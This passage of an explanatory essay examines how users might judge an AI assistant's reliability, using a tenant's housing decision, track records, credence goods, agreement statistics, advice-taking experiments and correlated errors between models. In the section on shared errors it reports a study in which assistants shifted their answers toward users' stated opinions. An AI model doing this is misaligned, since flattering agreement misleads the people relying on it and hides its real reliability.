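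Critics also find some kinds of error more easily than others. When *Critical or Compliant?* gave its flawed arguments to AI models instead of people, the models usually caught contradictions and invented details but were much less reliable at noticing omissions. If the tenant asked a second assistant to criticise the advice to leave, it would probably notice a misquoted notice period but might well miss the cost of moving if the first assistant hadn't mentioned it.

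## Can users learn how reliable an aid is without checking its answers?

A tenant who can't judge the advice to leave, even with a second assistant's criticism of it, may still be able to judge the first assistant by its track record. If that assistant has been right nine times out of ten on questions like this one, its recommendation deserves some trust. Most people trust doctors and mechanics for similar reasons.

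This is an old problem in philosophy. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) is less pessimistic. It lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and the experts' past record.

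A novice can seldom test an expert's premises, but can watch two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce them too. They are an even poorer sign in a language model, which replies quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right.

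### Later outcomes

Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that someone who knows nothing about a subject can still check past answers, because a question can be beyond a novice at one time and easy at another. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will only have to look up. Similarly, a driver who could never have found the fault in a car can tell whether it starts after the repair. Success is stronger evidence when there were many possible answers. For example, a doctor who picks a medicine that works from tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed.

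A user needs several such outcomes to learn much about an aid's reliability. Even if the tenant could always tell, after a move, whether the assistant's advice had been right, they would need about 13 pieces of advice to distinguish an assistant that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. Someone who moves every four years would need about 50 years, and by then the developer would have replaced the assistant many times.

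The outcome also has to reveal whether the advice was right. If the tenant leaves and finds a pleasant flat, the advice looks good, but the tenant never learns what would have happened if they had stayed. Economists use the term "credence good" for a service whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term, extending a classification by the economist Phillip Nelson in which buyers can judge some goods by inspecting them before they pay, such as a shirt, and others by using them, such as a bottle of wine. Darby and Karni's typical example was repair work, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006).

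After a car repair, the driver can therefore tell that the car works, but not whether it needed everything on the bill. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a mechanic who replaces brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. Bad outcomes can also mislead, since a wisdom tooth that was healthy at the last check-up may later start to hurt.

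Competition between sellers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) modelled a competitive market in which customers can't assess the service they need before or after buying it, and proved that it has no equilibrium without fraud. The result doesn't carry over directly to AI assistants, which don't earn money by recommending needless repairs. But the tenant who asks an assistant for advice is as badly informed as the driver who asks a mechanic, and a developer has less to gain from improving advice if customers can't tell that it has improved.

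### Agreement with one's own judgement

Users who never learn the outcome can still compare an aid's answers with their own. How much they learn depends on how good their own answers are. Suppose that a user answers yes-or-no questions correctly at rate $u$ and an aid at rate $a$, and that their errors are independent, so that the aid is no more likely to be wrong when the user is wrong. They agree when both are right and when both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

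$$ua+(1-u)(1-a)=(1-u)+a(2u-1).$$

For a user who is right 90% of the time, each additional percentage point of accuracy in the aid raises the rate of agreement by 0.8 points. A user who is right half the time will agree with any aid on half of the questions, whether it is perfect or useless.

The number of questions needed to tell two aids apart follows from their rates of agreement with the user, $p_0$ for the weaker aid and $p_1$ for the stronger:

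$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

With this many questions, the user will mistake the weaker aid for the stronger one about 5% of the time and recognise the stronger one 80% of the time. The table compares aids that are right 60% and 90% of the time. Its first row also applies to someone who learns every outcome.

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with the 60% aid | Agreement with the 90% aid | Questions needed |
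|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 90% | 13 |
| 90% | 58% | 82% | 23 |
| 70% | 54% | 66% | about 100 |
| 55% | 51% | 54% | about 1,700 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

So the users who most need help learn the least from agreement with the aid. The calculation also depends on users knowing their own accuracy. A user might be right 70% of the time but believe the figure is 90%. An aid that is right 90% of the time will agree with this user on 66% of the questions, so the user will conclude that the aid is right only 70% of the time. Overconfident people will underrate a good aid, at least if its errors are independent of theirs.

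People can judge an aid's reliability from fewer questions if they know when their own answers are likely to be right. A user might feel sure about three questions in eight and get 95% of those right, but only 55% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 70%. If they count agreement with the aid only where they feel sure, and the aid is equally accurate on both kinds of question, they need about 17 such questions, which they will meet in a run of about 45. They would need about 100 questions if they counted every one equally.

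Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people do weigh agreement by confidence in this way. In their first experiment, 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which had more. They then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers and could change their answer. The task was hard enough that participants were right about 70% of the time. Two of the advisers were right on 80% of trials and two on 60%. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others received no feedback on individual answers.

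Accurate advisers had more influence on participants' answers even without feedback. Participants without feedback also tended to rate these advisers as more competent, but chance could explain that difference. The greater influence is surprising because participants had so little evidence. By the formula above, the advisers should have agreed with them about 62% and 54% of the time. Telling those rates apart reliably takes around 220 questions, but each participant heard each adviser only about 100 times. Confidence may have helped them, but the group averages could also hide many individuals who trusted the less accurate adviser more.

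### Questions with many possible answers

Yes-or-no questions are the hardest case for learning from agreement, because two people who are both wrong always agree. If a question has $k$ possible answers and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the rate of agreement becomes

$$ua+\frac{(1-u)(1-a)}{k-1}.$$

When $k$ is large, the second term almost vanishes and nearly every agreement is on the right answer. A user who is right 55% of the time would then agree with a 60%-accurate aid on 33% of questions and with a 90%-accurate aid on about 50%. The user could tell the two apart after about 53 questions instead of 1,700. This is Goldman's point about the doctor and the medicines, applied to two people who are unlikely to hit on the same wrong answer by luck.

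Being right 55% of the time is much harder when there are thousands of possible answers, and a user who never finds the right answer will never agree with an aid that does. Errors also don't always spread evenly across the possible answers. The price of the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle could be any number of cents, yet most people who get it wrong choose 10. Two people who agree on 10 cents have made the same mistake, and the many other possible prices don't make their agreement better evidence.

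### Shared errors

If a user and an aid tend to make the same mistakes, they can agree often even though the aid is poor. In a second experiment, also with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied how often each adviser agreed with participants separately from how often the adviser was right. In ten encounters, a participant would be right about seven times. One adviser agreed with an average of 5.5 of the right answers and 2.5 of the three wrong ones, and so agreed eight times but was right only six times. Another agreed with 5.5 of the right answers but only 0.5 of the wrong ones, and so agreed six times but was right eight times. This adviser was particularly useful when the participant was mistaken.

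Participants who received no feedback rated advisers who often agreed with them as more competent, while accuracy made no clear difference to their ratings. Accurate advisers still had slightly more influence on their answers. With feedback, accuracy mattered most for the ratings, but agreement still raised an adviser's rating.

In a third experiment, with 50 people, three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. One agreed more when participants felt sure, one agreed more when they felt unsure, and the third's agreement did not depend on how sure they felt. People without feedback tended to prefer the adviser who agreed with their confident answers, although that adviser's lead over the one who agreed with their unsure answers could be due to chance. People with feedback tended to prefer the adviser who agreed when they felt unsure, whose opinion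 added more to what they already knew. With about 25 people in each group and such an artificial task, the sizes of these effects may not apply elsewhere, but their direction fits the arithmetic.

Language models are likely to share people's errors because they learn from text that people wrote. An assistant may also agree with a user because the user has revealed an opinion. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants and found that all of them tended to adjust their answers to users' views. If the tenant mentions wanting to leave before asking for advice, the assistant's agreement may therefore be very weak evidence that leaving is a good idea.

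### Judging a source by its claims

A person with no independent answer can still judge a source by whether its claims fit what they already believe. If an acquaintance claims that vaccines cause autism, someone who believes otherwise has reason to trust the acquaintance less. If the acquaintance had seemed very reliable until then, that person also has some reason to become less certain of their own belief. Experiments cited in *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) suggest that people do something like this. The paper distinguishes this strategy from comparing a source's past claims with known outcomes, as one can with a pregnancy test.

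The same three researchers used simulations to test whether this works in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018). A simulated agent received ten reports from one source about whether a particular claim was true. The agent started out undecided about the claim and expected the source to be right two thirds of the time. After each report, it revised both beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A second agent revised only its belief in the claim. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for every combination of source accuracy and background rate of true claims. On average, the two agents ended up almost equally accurate, so revising its trust in the source helped the first agent very little.

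In the calculation, the first report that the claim is true raises the agent's belief in it from 50% to 67%. Trust stays at 67%, because an undecided agent has nothing to compare the report with. A second identical report raises belief to 80% and trust to 70%, and a third raises them to 90% and 75%. A source that repeated a falsehood three times would gain just as much trust, because the agent is checking the source's claims against a belief that came from the source.

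The agent's trust came much nearer to the source's real accuracy when it knew at the start how often claims of this kind were true, and that rate was close to 0% or 100%. But an agent in that position could already guess most answers without the source. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) describes a simulation of this strategy and concludes that it fails systematically in unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess when background knowledge is accurate enough.

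These results look much less hopeful than those of Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment because the listeners had less information. Participants in the dot task saw every pair of boxes themselves, so each trial gave them some independent evidence about the adviser. The simulated agent had only what the source reported about a single claim. A tenant who reads ten reasons for leaving, all from the same assistant, has little more information than the agent did.

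### Checking some answers but not others

In practice, most users check some answers, and they tend to choose the ones that are easy to check. This distorts their impression of the aid. Suppose that an assistant supplies 80 facts and 20 inferences, and that 2% of the facts and 20% of the inferences are wrong. The overall error rate is

$$0.8\times 2\%+0.2\times 20\%=5.6\%.$$

A user who can check only the facts will find an error rate of 2%. If they assume that the inferences are equally good, they will expect 0.4 errors among the 20 inferences, when on average there are four. Checking thousands more facts would make the 2% estimate more precise but no closer to the overall error rate of 5.6%. A user who knows nothing about the inferences can conclude only that the overall rate is between 1.6% and 21.6%.

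Spot checks avoid this bias if they include the kind of answer that the user can't check alone. The tenant could ask the assistant about housing cases that a lawyer has already worked through, or pay a lawyer to review ten pieces of its advice chosen at random. If 20% of the advice is wrong and the lawyer catches every error, the chance of finding at least one error is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. It takes more checks to show that an aid is reliable. After $n$ correct answers in a row, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, which is 10% after 30 answers and 1% after 300.

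The test cases also have to resemble the real ones. A published case and its solution may have been in a model's training data. Cases on which lawyers agree may be easier than the tenant's own, which depends partly on personal plans and next year's rents.

Checking the answers that look doubtful is a more efficient way to find errors than checking answers at random. *Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) models a similar choice, in which a quick look at many records determines which few get a thorough check. In this model, even a poor screening method can make the thorough checks much more productive, although screening four times as many records roughly doubles, at best, the gain from screening. But if half of the doubtful-looking answers turn out to be wrong, it doesn't follow that half of all the aid's answers are.

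### From one question to another

Few people keep a tally of agreements or draw random samples. Most see some answers and form an impression of what else the aid can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people form these impressions. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tests ranging from mathematics to law.

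For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change how well people expected it to do on the other. When people did generalise, they often relied on similarities that would make sense for a human. For example, people who saw a model correctly answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy became more confident that it could tell which of two actions was clearly wrong. The model, Llama-2, failed to do so, although the choice was between a stabbing and taking away a child's games as a punishment.

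A more capable model can serve its users worse than a weaker one. In an example by Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, and its user discovers this and gives it only arithmetic. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. If its user concludes that it can do all mathematics and asks it 50 questions about arithmetic and 25 about each kind of calculus, it will get 75% of them right, while the weaker model will get 100% of its arithmetic questions right.

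Vafa and colleagues compared people's likely expectations of eight models with the models' real performance. When right and wrong answers counted equally, the expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for a very cautious user, GPT-4 came last, though its score of 0.379 was only slightly below the top score of 0.392, from the much smaller model Alpaca. The expectations came from a program trained to predict people's judgements after a single answer, but real users see many answers and may learn where a model is weak.

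Later in 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that newer models solved more hard problems but still failed some that people considered easy. The models were not reliable enough at any level of difficulty for users to stop checking. The models in both studies are now old, and current ones make far fewer elementary mistakes. This may make people's expectations more accurate, but users also see fewer failures that might warn them about harder questions.

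An aid could help by stating how sure it is. Two of the advisers in Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment were always right when they sounded sure, and participants gave more weight to these advisers even without feedback. Language models often give a less useful signal. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, people judged the accuracy of the answers better.

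### A second source

The tenant might ask another assistant and find that it also recommends leaving. Goldman used Bayes' rule to work out what such agreement is worth. Let $H$ be the claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the two sources' each asserting it. Their agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}.$$

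The second fraction measures what the second source adds. If $Y$ is a devoted follower who repeats whatever $X$ says, the numerator and denominator are both 1 and the follower adds nothing. A follower who repeats only 40% of what $X$ says also adds nothing, as long as the follower is equally likely to repeat true and false claims. Goldman therefore rejects simply counting experts. A small group who reached their view separately can be better evidence than a large group who took it from one leader.

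When two assistants share some of their errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than if their errors were independent, but stronger than if one copied the other. Suppose a yes-or-no claim starts with even odds and each assistant is right 80% of the time. If both support the claim and their errors are independent, it is about 94% likely to be true. Now suppose the second assistant agrees with the first in 90% of the cases where the first is right and in 60% of those where it is wrong. The second is still right 80% of the time overall, but a claim they both support is about 86% likely to be true. If the second assistant copies the first, the figure is 80%, the same as for one assistant alone.

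Different AI models share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different developers. Two assistants may also rely on the same web page, or run on the same underlying model under different brand names. The tenant would probably learn more from a housing adviser who independently reads the lease and looks up local rents than from the second assistant, even if the adviser is no more accurate.

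### Reputation

The tenant doesn't have to collect all this evidence personally. Goldman argues that if novices can confirm that some experts have a good record, those experts can vouch for others, and the people they train are likely to be competent too. Many people can then benefit from a few checks by relying on reputation and credentials. One lawyer's review of an assistant's housing advice could help thousands of tenants.

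But somebody must have made the checks, and the reputation must depend on what they found. Customer ratings often don't meet this condition for credence goods. A driver who was sold unnecessary brakes may give the garage five stars, and the next customer may choose it because of the rating. Thousands of such ratings can reflect friendly service and low prices without showing whether the repairs were needed. In 2011, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter set up a laboratory market for credence goods with 936 participants. Allowing sellers to build a reputation made little difference, but holding them liable for inadequate service made a large difference.

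The interests of whoever publishes an assessment also matter. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI developer publishing test results for its own model has a similar interest in the outcome, so independent tests deserve more weight. A novice can often find out who paid for a test without understanding the test.

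A reputation also has to be about the same person or system the user is relying on. A surgeon's record is evidence about the next operation because the same surgeon will perform it. But a developer can replace the model behind an AI product without changing the product's name, so last year's reviews may describe a different system.

Even an independent, up-to-date test can have the same bias as the user who checks only facts. Testers prefer questions with known answers because they can score thousands of them automatically. A high score is good evidence that an aid is reliable on such questions, but much weaker evidence that it is reliable on advice like the tenant's, which has no known answer to score against.
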